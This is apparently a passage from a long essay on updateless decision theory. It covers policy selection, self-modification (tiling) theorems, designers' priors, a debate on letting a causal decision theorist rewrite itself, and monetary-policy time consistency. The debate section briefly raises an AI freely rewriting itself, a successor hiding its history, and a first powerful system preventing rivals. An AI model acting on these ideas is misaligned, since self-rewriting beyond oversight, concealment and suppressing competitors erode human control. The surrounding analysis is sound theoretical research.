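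MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent must stop conditioning on its observations as well as choose among whole policies. An agent that sees heads, updates, and only then compares the policies of paying and refusing will still refuse, because each policy is now worth the same as the corresponding act.

### The two buttons

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 give the same answer in counterfactual mugging because only one observation there calls for a decision. Their answers can differ when an agent has to coordinate its responses to several observations.

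Demski and colleagues give a simple example. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second request, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

Consider a UDT 1.0 agent at the second request. It varies only its response to "second request" and relies on its prior for its response to "first request". Let r be the prior probability that the other response is red, and suppose that r is the same whichever button it presses now. Its options are worth:

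red: r × 5 = 5r

green: (1 − r) × 10 = 10 − 10r

Red is better if r is above 2/3. At r = 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green is worth $1. If the agent has the same expectation about the second request when it faces the first, it presses red then too. It ends up with $5 instead of $10, and its expectation that it would press red at the other request turns out to be correct.

A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies:

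| First request | Second request | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |

The agent presses green both times, whatever its prior. Each row of the table specifies both responses, so the agent never has to guess what it will do in the other situation.

UDT 1.0 would also lead the agent to press green if it could not tell the two requests apart, because a single response would determine both presses. The same is true if the agent thought its responses were logically dependent and would almost certainly match. One might therefore hope to repair UDT 1.0 by giving the agent better beliefs about logical dependence.

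The example that led Dai to change the theory counts against this repair. Someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. If each copy believes the other will choose as it does, both options look worthless. If each believes the other will choose differently, both options look equally good, and two copies that break ties in the same way will choose the same option and get nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent finds that two policies tie for best, "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2" and the reverse. Both copies consider the policies in the same order, so they select the same one and each get $10.

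Some readers objected that a UDT 1.0 agent can also succeed here if it starts out certain that copy 2 will choose B. Likewise, it presses green in the two-button problem if r is below 2/3. But in these cases the designer has put the solution into the prior, and the decision rule contributes little.

Game theorists know the general point from games with imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something she knew or did. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), a player who takes the best action at each point may not be following the plan that was best at the outset. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) distinguishes the best plan from an equilibrium, in which the player has no reason to change her action at any one point if her other actions stay the same. Pressing red twice is an equilibrium in this sense. *Imperfect-Recall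 Games* (2024) argues that AI agents should judge each action by its effect on the utility expected before the game began, even if they can control only the present action. A UDT 1.0 agent judges its actions this way and can still press red both times.

UDT 1.1 as written also considers only policies that assign one definite action to each observation. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), some policy of this kind is always optimal if the agent never passes through two indistinguishable decision points in one run. When it does, randomising can help. Suppose the two requests look identical and the experimenter pays $10 only if the presses differ. An agent with a fixed response gets nothing, while one that tosses a coin each time gets $5 on average. To handle problems like this, UDT 1.1 has to consider randomised policies too.

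### Why the agent would leave itself alone

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will rewrite itself if it can. Updateless theories are supposed to remove the need for such rewriting, but according to Demski and colleagues, nobody had published a proof of this for UDT. Their proof is part of research on "tiling", the study of which properties an agent would have no motive to change in itself. Earlier work studied agents that had to prove that their successors' actions would be acceptable. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for these agents because it restricts what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Stuart Armstrong had observed that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities.

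Demski and colleagues treat self-modification as a kind of action that overwrites one or more entries in the agent's policy. The action also has an outward appearance, such as a robot applying a soldering iron to its own circuits. They assume that each such action has a look-alike that leaves the policy unchanged and that no observer could tell from the real one. The robot could, for example, pretend to solder.

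They then define a policy's effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its look-alike and making the changes that action would have made directly in the policy, until no self-modifying actions are left. For example, suppose an agent's policy before a counterfactual mugging is "solder in the response 'pay', and refuse on heads". The soldering overwrites the refusal, so the effective policy is "pretend to solder, and pay on heads".

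The proof relies on an assumption called Policy Fairness, that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility by the agent's prior. Given this, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself:

1. Take any policy m that includes self-modification, and call its effective policy e.
2. Since e contains no self-modification, working out the effective policy of e changes nothing and gives e again.
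3. So m and e have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. The agent has e on its list of policies. Whatever it could expect from m, it can also expect from e, without modifying itself.

In the example, soldering and pretending are both worth $450. The theorem doesn't determine how the agent breaks ties, so the agent might still solder, but it would pay nothing for the soldering iron.

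Some assumption about fairness is unavoidable, because an environment could punish every agent that does not modify itself. Demski and colleagues think it would be fair to punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python. Their condition is more exact than Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness, because it compares two policies of one agent in one problem, using one prior, and does not require matching problems for different agents.

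The condition still rules out many cases. An agent violates it if it expects a bribe for rewriting itself, whether or not the bribe would ever come. The condition also fails in the programming contest where a CDT submission did better than a TDT one because the opposing programs responded to how the submission reasoned. Finnveden's argument about successors describes another exception. If soldering in "pay" today and deciding to pay tomorrow are evidence of different things about other agents, they can have different expected utilities even though the outward behaviour is the same. The theorem also assumes that modifications always work as intended and never form loops in which one change keeps undoing another.

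Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy in one comparison, so there is no later decision-maker for the earlier one to trust. With 20 yes-or-no observations and two actions, the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits. That is too many to compare in advance, so any real agent will have to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed the Vingean principle, that a good theory of trust should allow for a later agent whose choices the earlier one cannot predict. The earlier agent would have to trust the later one because of how it chooses.

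UDT 1.0 fits this principle better, because the agent considers one response at a time and remains uncertain about the others. But a UDT 1.0 agent sometimes wants to rewrite itself. Suppose that at the first request it can press green and also solder in "green" for the second. If it assigns probability 0.9 to its other response being red, soldering is worth $10 and just pressing red is worth $4.50, so it solders.

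To rule this out, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each action in it, judged separately, must be at least as good as the action the agent takes on that observation. The two-button example violates this assumption when r = 0.9, because pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but each press of green looks worse by itself.

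Given both assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to solder. Suppose it did on some observation, and therefore soldered. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the look-alike action in that version must then be at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the strict preference. The paper itself objects that the agent trusts itself only because the proof assumes that its separate decisions together form a good policy.

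A further theorem comes closer to what they want. It covers only self-modifications that overwrite a single entry and do not install another self-modification. It also needs the agent to have four beliefs:

- Soldering in a later action is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the policy already contains that later action.
- The agent will follow UDT 1.0 later, although it need not know what it will then do.
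- The later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of present and later actions.
- Doing the best thing now, and later doing whatever a search for the best pair would select, is worth at least as much as the best pair itself.

The proof moves from soldering to leaving things alone in steps that never lose value. Soldering is worth the same as a pair of actions, pretending now and taking the installed action later. That pair is worth no more than the best pair. By the last belief, the best pair is worth no more than acting well now and later doing whatever the search selects. The agent is certain that it will be using UDT 1.0 later and that UDT 1.0 will select that same later action, so it can expect at least as much value from not soldering as from soldering.

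Here the agent does reason about a later self that it cannot fully predict. An appendix proves a similar theorem using a stronger coordination assumption, that learning how the agent responds in one situation would never change which response is best in another. The two-button example violates this assumption whatever the agent's prior, because the right button to press always depends on the other press. The main theorem's coordination assumption fails in this example only if the prior leans far enough towards red.

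The authors have reservations about this theorem too. It places severe limits on self-modification, which they expect to relax. They doubt that a learning agent could ever do without some limit, since it would never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The agent must also hold accurate beliefs about its own expectations, which is hard to arrange consistently. The belief about the search for the best pair is demanding as well. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe all these results as sketches, and have only conjectures about agents with limited computing power.

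### The claim that nothing else is stable

These theorems are about whether an updateless agent is stable. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on versions of UDT, makes the converse claim that only a completely updateless agent is stable. He argues that building a successor amounts to committing to a policy for the whole future. An agent that chooses its successor by expected utility will choose the policy that is best by its present probabilities, and will want the successor to keep to that policy whatever happens. The successor can be identical to the agent only if the agent already follows such a policy.

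An agent that is stable in every decision problem must update on nothing, because one can construct a counterfactual mugging for anything it updates on. Suppose the agent updates on an observation o with prior probability h between 0 and 1. A predictor asks for $100 if o occurs, and otherwise awards a prize if the agent would have paid. Beforehand, the agent wants to bind itself to pay if (1 − h) times the prize exceeds 100h. With h = 0.9, any prize above $900 is enough. But once the agent observes o and updates, it refuses to pay.

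That argument depends on the words "in every problem". Where no predictor links the branches, an agent that updates already follows the policy that is best from the prior, as the person with the umbrella does. An agent certain it will never meet a predictor can therefore keep updating and has no motive to bind itself. An agent that thinks such meetings are possible but rare does have a motive to change, though perhaps a weak one.

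The claim also assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities, uses it to maximise expected utility, and can fully specify a successor's behaviour. Soto doubts that real agents meet these conditions. He thinks they are more like collections of rules of thumb that have survived selection. He compares someone who tries to settle her whole future policy now to a board-game player whose planned move turns out to be illegal.

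Complete updatelessness does not guarantee stability either. The UDT 1.0 agent that soldered in "green" was unstable even though it had not updated on anything. To be stable in every problem, an agent must refuse to update, must coordinate its own responses, and must face only problems that are fair in the required sense. Even then, it is stable only relative to its prior, which may be a bad one.

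### Refusing to update and refusing to learn

On Yudkowsky's account, an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted it to react in that situation. It doesn't use what it learns to reconsider which policy to follow, so learning can't bring it into conflict with its earlier self, and it has no need to stay ignorant. People sometimes think that such an agent ignores what it sees or would rather not look, and Soto had written in places as if updateless agents were afraid of information. Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise updatelessness in that description.

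Soto agreed, and said he had been exaggerating for illustration. He worried that the prior must determine in advance which information the agent's actions will depend on, and that agents with different priors might settle this in incompatible ways.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, again with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, shows the agent reacting to what it sees. There are four policies:

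| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Prior expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best policy assigns different actions to the two observations, so an agent that follows it has to look into the box and act on what it sees. If the box is empty, the agent takes the $1,000 in the other one, as an updating agent would. MacDermott and colleagues use the top and third rows to compare what CDT and EDT agents would gain by committing in advance with what they get without committing.

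In another of Dai's examples, an updateless agent learns from experience in the ordinary way. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, so the lower that probability, the larger the penalty. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent begins with 1/2, then states 4/9 if the first ball is red and 5/9 if it is white.

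The agent can work this out from a prior that gives equal weight to all 252 possible orders of the colours. Its response to "one red ball so far" affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. The next ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, so under a logarithmic score the agent does best by stating 4/9. The same reasoning gives its best forecast after any other sequence of draws. Stating 1/2 every time would score −10. The agent scores about −7.98 whatever the order, because the ten probabilities it gives to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252. It chooses all these forecasts using the same fixed prior, even though they change with almost every draw.

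Demski and colleagues combine the two kinds of case in a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin has an unknown bias. Under the agent's prior, every bias is equally likely. The agent first sees some practice tosses. Let h be the probability of heads the agent would assign if it updated on those tosses. The stakes are still $100 and $1,000.

Suppose that after tails, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done on heads after the same practice tosses. What the policy prescribes after one run of practice tosses then affects the payoffs only after that run. Paying has an expected value of 1,000 × (1 − h) − 100h, which is positive if h is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row, h is 9/10 and the agent pays. After ten, h is 11/12 and it refuses. Although the agent never replaces its prior, it makes the same choices as an agent that updated on the practice tosses before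 committing itself.

Suppose instead that after tails, the predictor awards the prize with a probability equal to the prior probability that the agent would pay, summed over every run of practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after one run now raises the chance of winning the prize after every run. Averaged over the possible biases, tails has a probability of one half. If a particular run has prior probability w, paying after it adds w × (0.5 × 1,000 − 100h) to the value of the policy. This is positive for every h, so the agent pays even after a thousand heads in a row.

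Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT 1.1 agent behaves as if it had updated on exactly the information that the predictor's reasoning takes into account, and that the practice tosses are irrelevant in this last case. The tosses don't change what the agent does at these stakes, but they still affect how likely it is to lose the money, and they would change its choice if the predictor demanded more. If the predictor asked for $600, paying would add w × (500 − 600h), so the agent would pay only after runs that left h below 5/6.

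## What a designer should build, and from which starting point

### The best act and the best program

The designer of an updateless agent chooses its prior and decision theory. Installing a program is an act with consequences, so a designer who accepts CDT can ask which program would cause the best results, and that program often does not follow CDT.

In ordinary blackmail, for example, a CDT designer who expects the researcher to study the finished code installs a program that refuses to pay, for the same reason that a CDT agent would bind itself in advance. She does the same for retro blackmail, because she is about to write the original code that the researcher will study.

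Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which specifies the acts that are rational, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. Someone who thinks the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness may still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because people who calculate make mistakes and lose the trust of others. Similarly, someone can accept CDT as the criterion and reject it as a procedure for machines. Some people who favour CDT say they would not build AI systems that always follow it.

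If they are right, much of the dispute between the theories makes no difference to a designer. For example, when a predictor will examine the finished program before filling the transparent boxes, designers who accept CDT, EDT or UDT will all install a program that takes one box when it sees the million. Barnett addresses the designer's question directly in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, and proposes a policy-based form of CDT that focuses mainly on predictors and simulations of the agent's behaviour.

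Critics of FDT have complained that Yudkowsky and Soares compare unlike things, since CDT and EDT assess acts and FDT is at best a recipe for successful agents. Defenders can answer that success is the right test for both. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) describes a family of theories that aim to connect rationality more closely to success than the standard theories do. On this approach, decision theorists test candidate theories much as scientists test medicines, to find out which bring about what is valuable. The test does not favour EDT. Greene argues that although EDT agents get rich in the original Newcomb's problem, their success does not generalise, and they do badly when the boxes are transparent.

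### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard argument for separating the two questions. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, because they could help the police find him. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by making them and leaves before the police arrive. Parfit called this rational irrationality, because it was rational for the man to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

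David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that acts which express a rational disposition are rational too. Another of Parfit's examples counts against this. Two people share an island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so the other has to work as his slave. The slave can end this by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since there would be no point in threatening him. The change is rational because the risk of another threat is small. But suppose the man with the bomb has a lapse and makes a threat anyway. Parfit thought that ignoring it would be irrational because it would kill them both, however useful the disposition had been.

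Gauthier's defenders can correctly reply that the slave is free because he is someone who would ignore even this threat, but that explains why the disposition was worth having, which Parfit had already granted. Parfit's examples weaken the argument from instability, which holds that an act is rational if it would be rational to bind oneself to it. They give a designer no reason to avoid installing the disposition. She only needs to estimate how often such lapses will occur and how much harm they will do.

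Schwarz describes binding as turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. If so, the program that refuses is not irrational, because it makes no decision that could be irrational. But this description fits a drug or an unbreakable contract better than it fits a UDT agent, which still compares policies when the demand arrives and would act differently if the details were different.

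A designer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that blackmailers would avoid a CDT agent with a vengeful streak just as they would an FDT agent. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

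In the virus example, a CDT agent with a grudge will refuse to pay if it values keeping the money from the blackmailer more than the extra $50 million that refusing costs. This works even in retro blackmail, because the grudge is already in the agent's original code. But the designer does not share the grudge. If someone would release the virus whatever the forecast, a UDT agent pays, while the vengeful agent refuses and wastes $50 million of its designer's money. The designer could try to limit the grudge to people who acted on a forecast, but she would then have to specify by hand the cases that a UDT agent works out for itself.

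### Whose probabilities the agent keeps

A designer who chooses an updateless program must also choose its prior. Suppose she is building an agent for counterfactual mugging with the $1,000 prize. Let p be her own probability that the coin lands tails, so that the predictor pays out. Her options are worth:

payer: 1,000p − 100(1 − p)

refuser: $0

The payer is the better program only if 1,100p exceeds 100, where p is the probability of tails, so p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. A designer who thinks the coin is fair expects a payer to gain $450. If she suspects the coin is heavily weighted and gives tails a probability of 1/20, she expects a payer to lose $45 and builds a refuser. A colleague with the same decision theory and goals who gives tails a probability of 1/5 expects a payer to gain $120 and builds one.

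If only the agent's policy matters, the designer can do no better, by her own estimate, than to give the agent the prior she holds as she writes the program. An updateless agent with her probabilities and values picks the policy she would pick. A neutral prior, such as one half for each side, might seem fairer, but it would make the agent pay. A designer who gives tails a probability of 1/20 would then expect to lose $45 every time the agent played.

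This doesn't settle what to build when several people own the agent. If the two colleagues average their probabilities, tails has probability 1/8 and a payer has an expected value of $37.50, so they build a payer, although one of them expects it to lose money. UDT gives no reason to prefer one owner's probabilities to another's, or to the average.

### A designer who already knows

Suppose the designer has seen the coin land heads before she starts work. Her p is then zero, so an agent that pays is worth −$100 to her, and she builds one that refuses. If she gives the agent her own prior, it can be completely updateless and still refuse, because that prior already includes the result of the toss.

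The same thing can happen with a digit of pi in place of the coin. Suppose the predictor looks up a distant digit, asks for $100 if it is even, and considers awarding the prize if it is odd. A designer who has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half and builds an agent that pays, while a designer who has calculated it and found it even builds one that refuses.

Refusing to update may therefore only move the conflict from the agent to its designer, depending on what the predictor examines.

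Suppose the predictor examines only the finished program. If the coin had landed tails, the designer would have seen that and installed a payer, since a willingness to pay on heads costs nothing after tails. A designer who looks at the coin first and chooses the program accordingly gets $0 on heads and $1,000 on tails, for an average of $500. A designer who builds a payer without looking averages $450. Looking is therefore worth $50 on average, and she would have endorsed it before the coin was flipped.

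Now suppose the predictor has modelled the designer too, which puts her in the position the agent was in before. If the coin lands tails, the predictor works out which program she would have installed after seeing heads, and awards the prize only if that program would have paid. A designer who looks at the coin first and updates will install a refuser on heads, so she wins nothing on tails and averages $0. If she doesn't look, she can still average $450 by installing a payer. Before looking, she would therefore pay up to $450 to stop herself from looking, or to bind herself to build a payer whatever she sees.

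The table shows which program each kind of designer installs, assuming that the model of the designer is perfect and that an EDT designer treats her choice as evidence of what the model shows.

| What the predictor examines | What the designer knows | CDT designer | EDT designer | UDT designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished program | Not how the coin landed | Payer | Payer | Payer |
| The finished program | Heads | Refuser | Refuser | Refuser |
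| An earlier model of the designer | Not how the coin landed | Refuser | Payer | Payer |
| An earlier model of the designer | Heads | Refuser | Refuser | Payer |

In the third row, the CDT designer treats the prize on tails as settled, as a CDT agent does once the predictor has copied it. The claim that all designers would build the same agents is true in the first two rows, where the forecast depends only on the program. It fails when someone has forecast the designer's own choice, because the scenario is then already under way when she chooses.

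### Freezing the designer's beliefs

A natural compromise is to build a UDT agent that starts with everything the designer believes when she finishes it. Suppose she finishes on Tuesday, having seen a coin land heads on Monday. Like an EDT agent's successor, her agent will pay a mugger who tosses a coin on Wednesday but refuse one who asks for payment based on Monday's toss.

The agent's behavior depends on when the designer learned the result, not on when the event occurred. If a coin landed on Monday but nobody has looked at it, the prior still gives heads a probability of one half, and the agent will pay when told that it landed heads. A CDT agent's successor, by contrast, ignores old forecasts whether or not anyone knows their content. But if a problem depends on something the designer already knew, the frozen prior cannot protect the agent, and it acts like one that has updated.

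To protect the agent in those problems too, the designer would have to install a prior that omits some of what she knows. By her present beliefs this is a loss, since the agent would give $100 to Monday's mugger and she knows that the coin landed heads. Only a designer who is herself updateless would do it, and she would still have to decide how much to omit. She can easily leave out the result of one toss. But if a predictor bases the game on a law of physics or a fact about her upbringing, she has no obvious earlier state of mind from which to take the probabilities.

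### Letting the agent choose its own successor

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, has argued that designers should build a causal decision theorist with the right goals and let it rewrite itself. It would soon replace itself with whatever agent it expected to cause the best results, and if FDT agents do well in the world, the replacement should be much like one. He also argues that because nobody has fully specified an FDT agent, researchers would do better to work on other problems, such as how to give a system goals that concern the outside world. He puts the chance of a good outcome from a superintelligent causal decision theorist with the right goals above 99%.

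Some people object that such a successor is opaque, because designers would have to reason about what the agent will turn into instead of what it will do. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked why designers who trust the agent's decisions wouldn't also trust its decision to replace itself. If they don't trust its decisions, he argued, they are in trouble whatever it turns into. He granted that a poor decision theory would do some harm, but thought other problems in building safe systems were more pressing.

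Trust can be partial, however. A client can trust an accountant with the books but not with choosing her replacement, if she has a blind spot and would favor candidates who share it. A CDT agent's successor likewise inherits its disregard for forecasts already made from the agent's old code. Someone who thinks this disregard is an error can still rely on the agent for nearly everything else.

Even a designer who accepts CDT has a reason to write the refusal in from the start, because she acts earlier than the agent does. Her choice of program causally affects every forecast that anyone makes from the original code, including those made before the agent can first rewrite itself. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a blackmailer will copy the original version and get $100 million from it, leaving the refusal out costs her $100,000 on average. She has to weigh that against the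 work of writing it and the risk of getting it wrong. Cohen's proposal makes most sense if the period before the rewriting is short and few people will ever make forecasts from the first version.

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns bargaining. Suppose a CDT agent proposes how to divide $10 with another agent, and both get nothing if the other agent refuses. If the other agent is an FDT agent that predictably refuses any offer below $9.99, the CDT agent offers $9.99, since keeping one cent is better than getting nothing. Yudkowsky claims that the CDT agent's successor would do the same, because the CDT agent also treats the other agent's stance as fixed when it chooses the successor.

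Cohen answered that the other party would need a way to tell which agents to treat like this. Almost any AI has a causal decision theorist somewhere in its ancestry, if only a human programmer. Another participant in the exchange suggested that the successor could hide its history. Cohen also thought that the first very powerful system could prevent any rival from appearing, and that the outcome would count as safe only if it could. His answer has some force even on the usual account of the successor. If the other party does not exist yet and will respond to how the successor bargains, the CDT agent has a causal reason to build a tough bargainer. Yudkowsky has to assume that the other party will ignore any attempt to do this, so the dispute becomes about who manages to commit first.

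Yudkowsky accepted a CDT agent for a first, limited task, provided that it reasons only about a narrow range of things close to it in space and time and cannot freely rewrite itself. Cohen's proposal, however, depends on the agent being able to freely rewrite itself.

A further objection concerns agents elsewhere in the universe whom nobody here can ever affect. If some of them reason as the machine does, an FDT agent would cooperate with them, but a CDT agent and all its successors would not. People who think most of what matters lies beyond our causal reach see this as a potentially enormous loss. Cohen thinks nobody can do anything about such places. He says he would defect against a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although he would rather be someone who didn't.

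### Central banks and the first period

Economists face a similar choice when they advise governments. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government's best plan may stop being best once people have acted on it. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If it could commit to never building dams there, nobody would build houses. Without that commitment, people build them because they expect that dams will then be worth their cost and the government will provide them. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize describes this as a fundamental time consistency problem that affects tax and monetary policy.

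In later work on taxation, Kydland and Prescott pointed out that the conflict arises even in a world without uncertainty, where the government learns nothing new. If the government solves its problem again after the first period and takes past decisions as given, the new plan contradicts the old one. In this respect, the case is more like that of the program that would rewrite itself before someone copies it, but not afterwards, than like a counterfactual mugging.

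Monetary policy provides the clearest formulas. Let π be inflation and x the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if prices were fully flexible. In each period the central bank suffers a loss of π² + λx², where λ is the weight it puts on output. It is constrained by the Phillips curve:

π = β × (inflation that people expect next period) + κx + u

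Here β is a discount factor slightly below 1, κ measures how strongly the output gap affects inflation, and u is a shock to costs, such as a rise in firms' profit margins. A plan that is optimal from its start date has one rule for its first period and another for every later one:

first period: π = −(λ/κ)x

later periods: π = −(λ/κ)(x − last period's x)

Sauer (2010), in *Discretion Rather Than Rules?*, derives both. They differ because inflation in a later period matters both when it occurs and one period earlier, when people's expectations of it affect what firms charge. Inflation in the first period has no earlier period to affect, so the bank can ignore what people expected it to be.

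To see the temptation, suppose there are two periods, λ, κ and β all equal 1, a cost shock of 1 occurs in the first period only, and people expect no inflation after the second. Economists call it discretion when a bank chooses afresh in each period.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | π = 0.5, x = −0.5 | π = 0, x = 0 | 0.50 |
| Commitment | π = 0.4, x = −0.4 | π = −0.2, x = −0.2 | 0.40 |

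The bank can reduce inflation in the first period by promising slightly falling prices in the second, because the promise lowers expected inflation. When the second period arrives, that benefit is in the past. Keeping the promise then adds a loss of 0.08 and breaking it adds none, so a bank that reconsiders will break it. If people foresee this, the promise doesn't lower their expectations, and the bank's loss is back at 0.50.

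A plan of this kind also looks arbitrary, because the bank ignores past expectations in the first period and promises never to do so again. If it could start a new plan each year, it would ignore them each year. Woodford (1999), in *Commentary*, proposed a "timeless perspective", under which the bank applies the rule for later periods from the very beginning. Dennis (2010), in *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?*, explains that the bank acts as it would have wished to commit itself to act at some date far in the past, taking account of the random events since then. According to Sauer, Woodford compared this to a contract made behind John Rawls's veil, which hides from people their own position in society. Dennis reports that Norges Bank, the Norwegian central bank, used the timeless perspective in its published interest-rate forecasts.

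An agent that adopts Woodford's rule, like a UDT agent, follows a policy from an earlier standpoint without ever having committed itself to it. But a UDT agent would not always adopt the rule in the first period, because restraint now is worthwhile, by the prior, only if last period's expectations depended on what the bank would do now. If people had correctly worked out how this bank would behave, as a competent predictor does, a UDT bank would show restraint. If they had simply assumed that the old, discretionary policy would continue, their expectations did not depend on the bank's present choice, and a UDT bank would have no such reason for restraint.

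The loss from doing so depends on last period's output gap, g. In the two-period example, a bank that follows the timeless rule from the start loses 0.40 + 0.6g² in total. If g is zero, it does as well as under full commitment. If g is above about 0.41 or below about −0.41, it does worse than under discretion, because it has to act in the first period as though last period's boom or slump had left it with an obligation to the public.

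Larger models show the same pattern. With one common set of parameters, Dennis finds that full commitment improves on discretion by 4.3%. The timeless rule does as well as full commitment if last period's gap was zero and there is no initial shock, but it does worse than discretion once that gap exceeds about 0.5%. In Sauer's main model, the timeless rule's loss is 6.7% lower than discretion's when starting from a steady state. Discretion does better if the last gap was 1.5% and a 1% cost shock strikes at the start, conditions he considers quite realistic.

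The timeless rule usually does better than discretion when results are averaged over all possible starting conditions. McCallum and Nelson, in *Timeless Perspectives vs. Discretionary Monetary Policy In Forward-Looking Models*, found it at least as good on average in every case they examined. Sauer finds exceptions, but most of them need unusual parameters. If only one parameter is changed at a time, discretion does better on average only when β is below 0.839, λ is above 5.28 or κ is below 0.002. Economists normally use values of 0.97 to 1 for β, 0.01 to 0.25 for λ, and 0.01 to 0.1 for κ. Discretion can also do better if all three are near the ends of these ranges that are unfavourable to the timeless rule.

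Such averages give little weight to the first period, when the timeless rule performs badly. Dennis therefore averages only over the past conditions that the timeless rule takes into account, and keeps the present state of the economy fixed. By this measure, discretion can win when the Phillips curve is flat, because the bank then needs large swings in output to control inflation, and the timeless rule turns those swings into commitments that the bank must honor later. Petrella, Rossi and Santoro, in *Discretion vs Timeless Perspective under Model-Consistent Stabilization Objectives*, conclude that discretion is unlikely to win if the bank's losses are derived from household welfare. They object that earlier studies mostly used losses unrelated to what households want.

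Jensen and McCallum (2010), in *Optimal Continuation versus the Timeless Perspective in Monetary Policy*, argue that a central bank that wants one rule for all time can do better on average with a different rule from Woodford's. In this model, their rule multiplies last period's gap by β before subtracting it, so the past counts for slightly less. It does better because it is chosen for its average results over all periods, whereas Woodford's rule is the later part of a plan that someone might have started long ago. Sauer notes, however, that discretion can beat any such rule if the starting point is bad enough. Dennis adds that a central bank in that position might well abandon the rule, which is why he does not count the timeless perspective as time-consistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense.

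## What refusing to update costs

### Why free information is usually worth having

In most decisions, an agent does better to find out more before she chooses. Suppose she can either pick an act now or first learn the answer to some question, and that learning it uses up nothing she values. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that the expected utility of learning first is never lower than that of choosing now, and that it is higher if there is any chance that the answer will change her choice. Janina Hosiasson had already published a proof in 1931, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

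The proof takes two lines. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible answers, and let U(e₁, a) be the expected utility of act a given e₁. The two options are worth:

choose now: the highest value, over all acts a, of P(e₁) × U(e₁, a) + P(e₂) × U(e₂, a) + …

learn first: the highest value of P(e₁) × U(e₁, a), plus the highest value of P(e₂) × U(e₂, a), plus …

An agent who chooses now must use the same act in every term, while one who learns first can use the best act for each. Each term for the agent who learns first is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first line, so her total is at least as large as the first line's total.

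Suppose a buyer is considering a used car that she thinks has a 60% chance of being good. She would gain $1,000 from a good car and lose $2,000 on a bad one. A mechanic who is right 90% of the time will give her a free report. The table shows how much each combination adds to her expected gain.

| | Favourable report (58%) | Unfavourable report (42%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $460 | −$660 | −$200 |
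| Walk away | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first figure is 0.54 × 1,000 − 0.04 × 2,000 = $460, where 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9) is the chance of a good car with a favourable report and 0.04 (0.4 × 0.1) is the chance of a bad car with a favourable report. Without the report, the buyer has to pick one row for both columns, and the better row, not buying, is worth $0. With it, she can pick the better figure in each column, for a total of $460. If the mechanic were right only 55% of the time, the two figures for buying would be −$30 and −$170, so she would not buy in either case and would lose nothing by ignoring the report.

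Refusing to update costs nothing here. A UDT agent also gets the $460, since the best policy under the prior is to buy after a favourable report and walk away otherwise.

Skyrms makes the proof's implicit assumptions explicit. The agent must be certain that she will conditionalise on what she learns and then choose the best act. Finding out must also not change her options or the facts that matter to them. An Abbott and Costello film shows how this second condition can fail. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it to check that it is dry, so he can't use it later.

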